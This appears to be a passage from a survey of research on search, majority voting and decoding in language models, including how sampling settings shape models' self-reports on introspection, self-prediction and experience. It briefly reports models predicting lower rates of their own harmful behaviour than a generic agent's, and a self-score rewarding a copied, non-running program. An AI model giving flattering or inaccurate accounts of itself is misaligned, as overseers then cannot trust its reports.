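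Another self-score failed in the same tests. When Ma and colleagues ran the self-evaluation search from Xie and colleagues on Llama-3-8B, accuracy on GSM8K was 63.9%, compared with 71.3% for ordinary decoding. They attribute the drop to overconfident scores. The same method had raised accuracy by eight points with Codex, so its benefit depends on the model that produces the scores. A similar search that used a reward model for scoring reached 86.5% with Llama-3-8B.

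### How accurate the scorer has to be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, controlled the scorer's accuracy directly. CodeLlama-13B wrote database queries and short Python programs. A simulated scorer with access to the right answer returned the true score with a set probability and the reverse otherwise. At 80% accuracy or below, tree search did worse than ranking five finished programs. At 90%, tree search improved sharply and began to outperform ranking, though it took at least 10 to 20 times as long.

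The next experiments replaced the simulated scorer with real ones. The table shows the percentage correct for tree search on two sets of database questions (Spider and Bird) and on GSM8K. The last row shows greedy decoding without search.

| Scorer | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B (the generating model) | 55.5 | 13.3 | 41.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.2 | 14.0 | 50.0 |
| CodeLlama-13B, sees program results | 62.5 | 22.7 | 46.0 |
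| GPT-3.5, sees program results | 66.0 | 22.7 | 51.0 |
| Simulated perfect scorer | 76.2 | 29.3 | 73.0 |
| No search | 62.3 | 16.0 | 39.4 |

On the database questions, using another model as the scorer changed almost nothing, but giving either scorer the results of running the program added between 6 and 10 points. New information helped, and a second language model reading the same text supplied little of it. In half of the 50 wrong judgments that Chen and colleagues inspected on Bird, CodeLlama had preferred a query that could not run. The GSM8K tree search figures come from only 100 problems, so differences of a few points there mean little.

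Their search rated each step by the highest score among the completions sampled from that step, which makes noise worse. Dalal and colleagues showed that this kind of maximum is inflated. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search averages the scores instead.

The clearest example of a self-score rewarding the wrong thing came from a different procedure in the same study. CodeLlama revised its GSM8K programs over several rounds and kept the version it rated highest, and accuracy fell to 10.2%. When asked to correct a program, the model tended to copy it and add an explanation in ordinary English. The explanation shared words with the problem, which raised the model's rating, but it also stopped the program from running. Adding a check that the program could run brought accuracy back to 42.2%, with the same model still doing the rest of the judging.

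*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on 23 sets of problems, using its matching process reward model, which is trained to score reasoning steps. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7%, beam search 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. The differences were not statistically significant, although the tree searches generated far more text. At least one of eight samples was correct for 79.8% of problems, so the model often produced correct solutions that the scorer did not pick.

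Cinquin and colleagues found that the reward model was least reliable early in a solution, where tree search depends on it most. The correlation between its scores and final-answer correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but 0.37 ten steps earlier. Beam search has to act on the early scores, whereas best-of-n can use the one at the end. Scores based on sampled completions avoid part of this problem, and *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that they guided search much more efficiently than pretrained process reward models did.

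Errors also add up over a long solution. Joo and Klabjan prove a version of the noise argument for searches with many steps, where the search fails if it loses its last workable candidate at any step. If the chance of that is 5% per step, only 36% of searches still have a workable candidate after 20 steps. More candidates per step make it more likely that the model proposes a good one, but also that a bad one gets a high score by chance. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) observed this effect on GSM8K and on harder problems, where search guided by a trained scorer beat repeated sampling when there were few samples but fell behind as the number grew.

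### Changing the search and keeping the scorer

Accuracy also depended on the search method. With the same model and reward model, Cinquin and colleagues tried greedy best-first search, which always continues the highest-rated unfinished solution anywhere in the tree. Its accuracy averaged 46.0%, about 26 points below beam search, and it completed fewer solutions than the other methods. A short unfinished solution contains few steps that could look wrong, so a search that compares solutions of different lengths may keep returning to the beginning. However, multiplying the score by a depth-dependent factor raised accuracy only to 48.1%.

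Smaller changes to the search can help. Monte Carlo tree search gives rarely visited branches a bonus, but it treats two wordings of the same idea as separate branches. In *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced the visit counts used for this bonus without changing the trained weights. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose by 3.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.7 for Qwen3-4B. They had trained those weights with the new counts, which may have given the new counts an advantage in the comparison.

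Joo and Klabjan changed the rule for keeping candidates by subtracting a penalty for similarity from the candidates' total score. Similar solutions tend to get similar errors from a reward model, so a beam full of near-copies can fail all at once. With Phi-3.5-mini-instruct and 64 candidates, the penalty raised accuracy on the competition problems from 66.4% to 70.2%. They also added random noise to the reward model's scores on 100 problems. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 reduced accuracy by 12.7% for the ordinary search and by 1.4% for the search with the penalty. A better search can therefore compensate for some of a scorer's errors without any new information about the answers.

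Dalal's experiment remains the cleanest comparison between perplexity and a reward model as scorers. At width one, the choice of scorer made a difference of at most half a point, because there was no selection and the scores went unused. At width four, the difference was 3.7 points for Qwen, 11.1 for Llama and 12.7 for Mistral. Widening the search gave the scorer's preferences more influence, which led to gains under the reward model and losses under perplexity. A wider search therefore gives more influence to the model's own confidence only if the search uses that confidence to rank or explore.

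## Experiments on majority voting and shared errors

Majority voting also relies on a self-score, the number of samples that end in each answer. People trust the winning answer because voting makes models more accurate on average and because agreement among samples looks like evidence of truth. Experiments support the first reason much better than the second.

### What a larger vote converges on

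Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question in 35% of its samples, one particular wrong answer in 45%, and many rarer answers in the other 20%. The right answer wins a vote of 25 samples about 29% of the time, a vote of 101 samples about 13%, and a vote of 401 samples about 1%.

Each sample adds an average of 0.1 votes to the wrong answer's lead, so the expected lead after n samples is n/10. The standard deviation of the lead is about 0.89√n, which grows more slowly. After 25 samples, the expected lead is 2.5 votes and the standard deviation is 4.4, so the right answer often wins by chance. After 401 samples, the expected lead is 40 votes and the standard deviation is 18. If the model gave the right answer 45% of the time and the wrong one 35%, the same three votes would pick the right answer about 71%, 87% and 99% of the time.

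*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves a general version. Let γ be the gap in probability between the two most common answers, and m the number of possible answers. A vote of n independent samples then misses the most common answer with probability at most

$$(m-1)\,e^{-n\gamma^2/2}.$$

This formula does not depend on which answer is true. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, conclude that without an answer key, agreement shows only that an answer is stable. In their tests, wrong answers outvoted correct ones on more than a quarter of the MATH500 problems for both GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

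With a large vote, the model in the example therefore nearly always gives its most common wrong answer, up from 45% of the time under sampling. Voting pushed answer A towards certainty in the same way in the twelve-text example.

The accuracy of majority voting depends on both the share of responses that are correct and whether the wrong ones agree with one another. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, give an example with 20 stored responses, eight of them correct. A vote of nine responses drawn from the 20 is right 20.5% of the time if all 12 wrong responses give the same answer, and 97.8% of the time if they all differ.

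### Better on average, worse on most questions

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested majority voting on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a subset of the graduate-level science test GPQA. Compared with a single sample, voting over 64 samples raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B. But it lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

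Both results can hold because the gains are larger than the losses. If the right answer is the most common one and has a share p of the samples, a very large vote raises accuracy on that question from p to 1. If a wrong answer is more common, the vote lowers accuracy from p to 0. For example, among ten hard questions, the right answer might lead with 45% of the samples on four and have only 20% on the other six, where a wrong answer leads. A single sample would then be right 30% of the time on average, and a large vote would be right 40% of the time, even though the vote does worse on six of the ten questions.

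Bahuguna's percentages overstate the harm from voting because they count every decline, however small. Some losses were substantial, though, with the worst question losing 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama. A few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 points.

In the ten-question example, voting raises average accuracy by ten points, but agreement can still mislead. Suppose one wrong answer gets 60% of the samples on each of the six questions that the vote gets wrong. The winning answer then has more support when it is wrong (60%) than when it is right (45%), so anyone who trusted the answers with the most agreement would pick the errors.

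*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 people on a graduate course had drawn from three GPT-4.1 models on GPQA Diamond and AIME questions, with 50 samples per question in each run. In all 12 comparisons, agreement among the samples predicted whether the majority answer was right, but the rank correlations were only between 0.20 and 0.59.

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, gave the most consistent answers on GPQA. In 77% of its runs, at least 80% of the samples gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those runs. GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate. Because the participants wrote their own prompts and did not record model versions, Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with one prompt and known versions. GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than the smaller model, and the two were equally accurate.

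### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Models that reason at length usually also differ from other models in their training, so comparing the two groups cannot show whether reasoning itself makes errors more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) avoids this problem by using Qwen3 models, whose prompt template has a setting that turns written reasoning on or off without changing the weights.

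Althoubi tested both modes at 8 and 32 billion parameters and added four models from the Olmo and Gemma families. Each of the eight configurations answered 1,171 problems eight times, giving 74,944 samples. The sampling settings stayed the same, so the comparison varies the distribution the votes are drawn from, not the decoder.

To measure how alike the errors were, Althoubi used a collision index. If n samples for a problem are wrong and n<sub>a</sub> of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

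$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

The index is the chance that two wrong samples picked at random give the same answer. Suppose five samples are wrong, and three of them give 12, one gives 7, and one gives 9. Three of the ten possible pairs match, so the index is 0.3.

The table gives the average index for the Qwen3 models and the percentage of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right. Althoubi calls these problems the danger zone because a vote on them can easily go wrong. AMC is another American mathematics contest, and MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions with ten options.

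| Test and model size | Collision, reasoning off | Collision, reasoning on | Danger zone, off | Danger zone, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, 8B | 0.379 | 0.509 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| MATH500, 32B | 0.297 | 0.487 | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| AIME, 8B | 0.141 | 0.263 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| AIME, 32B | 0.096 | 0.193 | 78.7% | 13.9% |
| AMC, 8B | 0.218 | 0.253 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| AMC, 32B | 0.163 | 0.594 | 31.4% | 4.8% |
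| GPQA Diamond, 8B | 0.650 | 0.771 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond, 32B | 0.609 | 0.744 | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, 8B | 0.601 | 0.748 | 21.4% | 15.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, 32B | 0.590 | 0.771 | 18.6% | 11.4% |

Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the increase might have come from a change in which problems they got wrong. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on problems where the model made at least two errors in each mode. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough of these problems, by a median of 0.124.

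The evidence is mainly that all nine differences point the same way. Most are too uncertain to be convincing individually, and they come from only two sizes of one model family. The experiment also doesn't show why errors become more alike. Reasoning might remove careless slips, which lead to many different wrong answers, so that more of the remaining errors come from misunderstanding the problem in the same way.

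The danger zone shrank from 36.9% of problems to 13.6% on average. This largely means that the models were right more often, but it explains why voting still worked. On MATH500, majority voting over eight answers raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 percentage points for the four configurations without reasoning and 1.1 points for the four with it. The gain was smaller with reasoning because there were fewer errors to correct. Voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups.

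When only a minority of samples have the right answer, a vote should recover it less often if the errors are more alike. Voting recovered the right answer on 9.8% of such problems with reasoning and 14.4% without it, but there were too few problems to rule out chance.

Althoubi also tried to improve the vote by giving more weight to confident samples. Six weighting methods each used one signal, such as the probability of the answer's tokens or the length of the response, and a seventh combined all six. Across eight configurations and five tests, the seven methods gave 280 comparisons with a plain vote. None showed a significant improvement after correction for multiple comparisons, and only five did before correction, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. The weights changed the winning answer in 1.5% of cases, and the new winner was right in 56.3% of those. With so few changes, the experiment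 could have missed a small benefit.

Bahuguna's data suggest one reason such weights have so little effect. When a Qwen2.5-7B sample disagreed with the most common answer, the log-probability of its chosen letter still typically exceeded that of the next-best letter by more than 20 nats, or odds of hundreds of millions to one. By that point the written reasoning had already determined the answer. Among samples for the same question, this margin did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

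Agreement was more informative in Althoubi's experiment than Ding's correlations might suggest. Across the Qwen3 comparisons, a correct answer had more agreement than a wrong one about 81–96% of the time (chance would be 50%), but only 74–77% of the time on GPQA Diamond alone. Agreement seems to work best when a test mixes easy and hard problems, since it separates the two fairly well. It is less useful for telling which of two hard questions the model got right.

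### Errors in every sample

A vote cannot correct errors that the model makes in every sample. Tan, Sun and colleagues call these self-consistent errors in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025). Whenever a model's greedy answer was wrong, they drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5 and checked whether all 16 answers meant the same thing. The questions came from a trivia test and a science test.

The models ranged from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Voting is therefore less likely to fix a larger model's remaining errors. The sampling temperature of 0.5 probably increased the number of self-consistent errors, because it makes samples more alike than plain sampling does.

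Tan and colleagues then tested how well several methods distinguish these errors from correct answers. On the science questions with Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy scored 0.46 on these errors and 0.88 on errors that varied between samples, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The low score follows almost directly from the definition, since semantic entropy measures how much samples differ in meaning, and for these errors they don't differ.

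More surprisingly, methods that do not compare samples also did worse on self-consistent errors. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.76 on errors that varied and 0.63 on self-consistent ones. A small network trained to detect errors from the model's internal activations fell from 0.92 to 0.79. The activations therefore still distinguish many self-consistent errors from correct answers, but less clearly.

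A second model helped with detection. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues had another model read each answer and trained a second network on that model's activations. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the detection score from 0.825 to 0.845 when the reader was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, fewer than the model that wrote the answers, and to 0.879 when the reader was a Llama model with 70 billion.

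### Where a wrong consensus comes from

Samples might agree on a wrong answer because the model favours it on that question, so independent draws often produce it, or because the samples are more alike than independent draws would be. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tried to separate these two explanations.

Their method needs several batches of samples for each question. For each batch in which the majority vote was wrong, they used the other batches to estimate how often the model gave each answer. They then simulated batches of independent draws with those frequencies, kept the ones in which the vote was wrong, and calculated how strongly the samples agreed. Dividing the simulated agreement by the agreement in the real batch gives the share of the real agreement that a fixed preference can explain.

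In Ding's GPT-4.1 data, fixed preferences explained 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. Zhang and colleagues also collected new samples from five open models, with four batches of 32 samples per question. In these samples, fixed preferences explained all of the agreement on both tests. The ratios were between 1.00 and 1.06, and the excess over 1.00 arose because they had to estimate each preference from only a few batches.

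The difference between the two sets of results may not come from the models. The batches in Ding's data came from people who used different prompts, so preferences may have differed between batches. When Zhang and colleagues let preferences vary between batches in their simulation, the simulation produced more than enough agreement on AIME. They note that their data cannot separate the effect of the model family from that of the collection method.

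The result for the open models is what one would expect, since with the same weights, prompt and settings, each sample is a separate draw from one distribution. It means that the samples don't have to influence one another for a wrong consensus to form. The preference for the wrong answer is already in the distribution, and the vote makes that answer win more often than it would under plain sampling. Responsibility is therefore divided between the weights, which determine the favourite, and the decoder, which amplifies it. (If a developer then trains on the winning answers, the weights can take on the amplified preference too.)

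### Overriding the vote

If a model's samples share an error, checking the winning answer should work better when the check adds new information. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) compared several checks on 150 competition mathematics problems. They started with a vote among 16 samples from each of three reasoning models: an 8-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B.

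The votes were right 78.4% of the time. When a vote was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 samples in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect method for choosing among them could have fixed fewer than half of the errors. Ma and Zhang therefore obtained eight new answers and replaced the winning answer only if enough of the new ones agreed on a different answer. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for four levels of required agreement.

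| Source of the eight new answers | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reasoning by the same model | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Programs written by the same model | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| Reasoning by a more accurate model | +8.6 | +5.0 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
| Reasoning by a less accurate model | −1.2 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

More reasoning by the same model almost never changed the answer. When the original vote was wrong, the eight new samples were too divided to support any answer in 60% of cases, and at least five of them confirmed the wrong answer in 31%. On these problems, scattered errors prevented a correction more often than shared errors did.

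Running programs helped at every level. When Ma and Zhang required six matching results, it corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and made no correct answers wrong. The same model wrote all the programs, so a misunderstanding of the problem could still affect every one, but the computer did the calculation. In a separate test with gpt-oss-20b, Ma and Zhang either ran the model's programs or asked it to predict their output. Running them raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while the predictions changed no answers. This suggests that the computation supplied the new information, although the changes came from only five questions.

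A second model helped most when it was more accurate, but the first model's vote may then be unnecessary. Adding Qwen3-30B raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 14 points at the lowest threshold, to 83.6%, while a vote of the same eight Qwen3-30B samples without the weaker model was 84.0% accurate. Ma and Zhang could not show that any of the six pairings was better than its stronger model alone. The gains may therefore come from the second model's accuracy rather than its independence.

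Saluru (2026), in *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering*, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 172 multiple-choice questions about short videos. Three runs scored 76.1%, 78.5% and 80.2%, and their majority vote scored 77.4%, which is one or two questions worse than the average run. When Saluru instead sent only the 31 questions on which the runs disagreed to Claude Opus 4.8, accuracy rose to 82.0%.

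The main comparison does not include Claude answering every question alone, so Claude may simply have been better at those questions. The method also leaves every unanimous answer in place, so it can correct errors that vary between runs but not the ones Tan and colleagues found hardest to detect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two different models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that this is more common among accurate models. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both missed. Tan and colleagues' figure of 9.6% is much lower partly because it includes questions that the second model got right, and counts only errors that the second model repeats consistently.

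Adding more models also has a limit, because no method that chooses among their answers can get a question right if every model gets it wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) looked for such questions across 67 models and found almost none in the multiple-choice version of GPQA Diamond, but some when the models had to write the answers themselves. With only four options, at least one of many models may pick the right letter by luck, so multiple-choice tests can make a group of models look more independent than it is.

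## Tests of what models say about themselves under different sampling settings

Suppose a user asks a model whether it would ever flatter someone, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6. Greedy decoding returns "yes" every time, just as it would if the probability were 0.99. Sampling at temperature 1 returns "no" 40% of the time, sampling at temperature 0.5 returns "no" 31% of the time, and a majority vote over 25 temperature-1 samples returns "no" about 15% of the time. A single recorded answer therefore depends on both the model's weights and the decoding method.

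The decoder can also change whether the model's answer about itself is true. Suppose that, when a user shows the model a bad poem, the first word of the reply determines whether it flatters, and the flattering word has a probability of 0.3. The model then flatters 30% of the time with plain sampling and never with greedy decoding. The statement "I sometimes flatter people about their poems" is therefore true under plain sampling and false under greedy decoding, although the weights are identical.

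### Guessing the temperature

Temperature is an extreme case because only the decoder uses it. The network computes the same probabilities for the first token at every temperature, so it can get information about the temperature only from the tokens already sampled.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its own temperature, and it usually denied having one. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered LOW. At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered HIGH.

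Comșa and Shanahan call this a minimal form of introspection. Their definition requires an accurate report and a causal chain from the internal state to the report. Here the temperature affects the style of the sentence, and the model reasons from that style to its answer. They contrast this with a model that described how it had written a poem and claimed to have read it aloud several times. That account most likely imitated human writers and had no such causal link to how the model produced the poem. The temperature examples were illustrations. Comșa and Shanahan did not measure accuracy, and they note that the model sometimes got the answer wrong.

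In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) replied that this definition is too weak. For example, a patient who learns of a fever by reading a thermometer has not introspected. The researchers propose that introspection must give more reliable information than an outsider could get with equal or less computation.

They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, running each prompt three times at each temperature. The prompts asked for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). All four models nearly always reported a HIGH temperature after a crazy sentence and a LOW one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Three of them also reported HIGH more often for unicorns and murlocs than for elephants.

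In a second experiment, each model judged whether sentences that it or another model had written were generated at a low temperature (at most 0.5) or a high one (at least 1.5). Accuracy was no better than chance, and models were no better at judging the temperature of their own sentences than other models were.

Two thirds of these prompts almost guarantee chance accuracy. A model that always answers HIGH after a crazy sentence is right half the time if half of those sentences come from high temperatures. The pooled figure could therefore hide a modest ability on the neutral prompts. The comparison also changed the decoding temperature along with the task. A model reflecting on its own sentence wrote its verdict at the temperature it was judging, whereas all the separate judgements used temperature 0.

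A model could in principle infer its sampling temperature from its own text better than an outsider could, because high temperatures produce more words that are unlikely under the model's own probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, a word drawn at temperature 0.5 provides on average about 0.16 nats of evidence for that setting over 1.5. If every word were a choice like this one, a ten-word sentence would typically give odds of about five to one. This calculation requires the model's probabilities, but the tested models seem to have relied on a general idea of what high-temperature text looks like, which any other model could apply equally well.

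### Self-knowledge that doesn't pass through the output

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, uses a definition of introspection that excludes the temperature example because it requires the internal state to influence the report directly, not through text the model has already produced. To test this, Lindsey added a pattern of activity representing a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, sometimes before they had written anything that could have revealed it.

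That detection rate comes from sampling at temperature 1, while the transcripts in the paper's figures come from temperature 0 (greedy decoding), where the rate could be quite different. Greedy decoding might never produce a detection if the models had a 20% chance of detecting each concept, but it would still produce a 20% rate if they always detected one concept in five and never the others.

Researchers also dispute what the models detected. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported injections in these trials too, which suggests that they were detecting something unusual, not specifically a change to their activations.

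### Predicting a greedy answer

In a self-prediction test, researchers ask a model what it would do and then check whether it does it. The result depends on how they decode both the prediction and the behaviour, even when the model's knowledge of itself stays the same. Suppose a model's first word is "The" with probability 0.6 and "A" with probability 0.4, and it gives the same probabilities when asked to predict that word. If both the prediction and the answer are decoded greedily, they always match. If the prediction is greedy and the answer is sampled, they match 60% of the time. If both are sampled, they match 52% of the time.

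Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, used greedy decoding for most of their tests. In one, the model had to name, without reasoning first, a particular word near the start of the answer it would give at temperature 0. That answer is not necessarily the model's most probable one. Scores ranged from 38.2% for Hermes 4 405B to 60.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. Across the benchmark's four tasks, models predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

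Another task used 196 ethical dilemmas, each with two options. The model reasoned about each dilemma and then stated a probability for each option, and the researchers averaged these probabilities over ten runs. They also asked the model to predict, without reasoning, what it would conclude after reasoning. For GPT-5.2, these predictions were closer to the reasoned probabilities than its immediate answers were.

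The target here is another statement by the same model, not its mode or base distribution. Agreement between the prediction and the target therefore doesn't show that either describes the model's behaviour. A model that writes "0.7" for an option may choose that option more or less than 70% of the time, and the test didn't measure how often it did. The predictions may also have improved because asking a model to anticipate a careful answer makes it answer more carefully, which has little to do with self-knowledge. Naphade and colleagues found that the self-prediction prompt spread Qwen3-32B's attention more widely over the dilemma, and they conjecture that this leads to a broader analysis.

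### Predicting a rate

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared models' predictions of how often they would behave in certain ways with how often they did. They used nine sets of behavioural tests and nine models, three of which they ran with reasoning both on and off. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed, separately for each school or university subject. The models made their predictions at temperature 0, but the researchers measured behaviour over repeated samples, with settings that varied between tests. The models therefore had to predict how often a behaviour would occur across responses sampled with those settings, rather than whether it would occur in their single most likely response.

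The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured rates across the conditions of each test.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same, but asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, shown the questions | 0.35 |
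| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself gave no better predictions than asking it about AI agents in general. The self-reports were also more flattering. When the question gave only a description, models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour at about 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's.

Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge the mismatch between greedy predictions and sampled behaviour, but argue that it can shift the predicted levels while doing little harm to correlations, which depend on how the predictions vary across conditions. This holds if the greedy answers still vary, but many did not. In a follow-up on wording with six of the models, 72% of individual answers were exactly zero when the description-only question was about the model itself, compared with 49% when the same question was about a generic agent.

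Greedy decoding can produce such constant answers even when the probabilities contain useful information. Suppose that a model answers "0%" with probability 0.9 and "50%" with probability 0.1 for history questions, while for law questions the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The average answer is 5% for history and 20% for law, but greedy decoding returns 0% for both. Blandfort and Pawar score a constant prediction as zero correlation. A small change in the probabilities can also move the most likely answer from 20% to 0%, so greedy decoding may have exaggerated the flattering shift.

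It probably doesn't explain the main result. Models that saw the exact questions made a separate prediction for each of up to 20 items, and the researchers averaged these predictions, which gives much finer distinctions. The question about generic agents still did just as well. Someone could measure what remains by repeating the description-only test with many sampled predictions per condition.

Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The new weights made the models better at predicting their behaviour but also changed that behaviour, so a model's self-description could be partly out of date. A self-description is a fixed point here if it is still accurate after the training that taught it. Gemma-4-31B's behaviour barely changed, and the model came close to a fixed point after one round. Llama-3.3-70B's behaviour changed about five times as much.

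The two studies need not contradict each other. The next few words of a greedy answer follow from one prompt, and the network may already be computing them when it makes its prediction. How often a model behaves a certain way across hundreds of conversations also depends on the temperature, the mix of questions and what the users say. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that such a rate isn't represented anywhere in a single pass through the network, which would explain why models can sometimes predict their next words but not these rates.

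### Removing the decoder from a rating

Researchers with access to a model's probabilities can avoid drawing an answer. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, asked eight open models to rate states such as how happy or interested they were on a scale from 0 to 9. They then averaged the ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. If a model gives 7 a probability of 0.4, and 2 and 3 a probability of 0.3 each, greedy decoding returns 7 but the weighted average is 4.3. The average uses the whole distribution, so it doesn't depend on a random draw or on which digit is slightly more probable.

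The researchers compared the ratings with probes, which estimate the same states from the model's internal activations. Where the two were clearly related, the probe reading from before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, while the reading from after the question explained 13.6%. Asking the question shifted the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did asking an unrelated question about the length of the last reply. Even with the decoder removed, the ratings weren't good measurements of the state before the question, because the question had already changed that state.

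Changing the sampling temperature has often had little effect on how models answer questionnaires. *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (2026) reports that, for a GPT-3.5 model fine-tuned to express given personality traits, accuracy on each trait differed by at most 6% from that under greedy decoding. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested five models that answered surveys as invented people, at six temperatures from 0 to 1.5. The setting had no effect on two of the models, so their six runs differed only by chance. Two others varied no more than those two, and the fifth varied slightly more but with no steady trend.

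These results are for scores summed over many questions, so changes in individual answers can cancel out. The answers also described assigned characters, which makes them weak evidence of what a model says when it speaks as itself. A decoder built to change personality can have a larger effect. *Interpolative Decoding* (2025) describes two ways of adjusting token probabilities to move a model's questionnaire answers towards a chosen level of a trait. One moved the answers gradually, while the other tended to make them jump between extremes. These methods are not search because they don't compare alternative outputs.

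### Reports of experience

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, studied a more contentious kind of self-report. Their main prompt told a model to focus on its own focusing and to keep feeding its output back into its input. They then asked it what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was, and a language model judged whether the answer reported an experience. One control prompt asked for a history of the Roman empire, another asked for ideas about consciousness, and a third condition asked only the final question.

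The table gives the share of answers that reported an experience.

| Model | Question only | Roman history | Ideas about consciousness | Focus on focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 100% | 82% | 22% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 2% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 (each) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66% |

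The experiment varied the prompt and the model but kept the temperature at 0.5, with 50 trials for each model and condition. Each model used the same decoder in every condition, so the prompts must have caused these differences by changing the model's probabilities. But the experiment can't show how often the models would report experiences under plain sampling, greedy decoding or any kind of search.

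Temperature 0.5 probably made the contrast look sharper. Suppose the first word of the answer decides whether the model affirms or denies an experience, and the affirming word has a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1. Temperature 0.5 squares the odds from 9 to 81, raising the affirmation rate to 98.8%. A set of 50 trials would then have a more than 50% chance of containing only affirmations. Similarly, a control with a 10% rate at temperature 1 would have a more than 50% chance of showing 0%. The 66% for Gemini 2.0 Flash would correspond to about 58% at temperature 1 and 100% under greedy decoding. Real answers depend on more than one word, so these figures only illustrate how large the effect could be.

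The models' own text may also have contributed. Before receiving the final question, each model wrote a passage about focusing that remained in its context. A model that had just described "awareness" might report an experience because that fits what it had written, much as ChatGPT and GPT-4 defended their early mistakes. The history prompt controls for writing a passage but not for its content. Researchers could separate the effect of the passage from that of the decoder by giving every model the same passages and changing the decoder only for the final answer.

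Berg and colleagues also altered internal features of Llama 3.3 70B that they associate with deception and role-play. After the focusing prompt, the model affirmed that it was conscious in 96% of trials with these features suppressed and 16% with them amplified. The researchers take this as evidence against simple role-play. Like the prompts, the intervention changes the probabilities before the decoder receives them, so it does not show how search affects these claims either.

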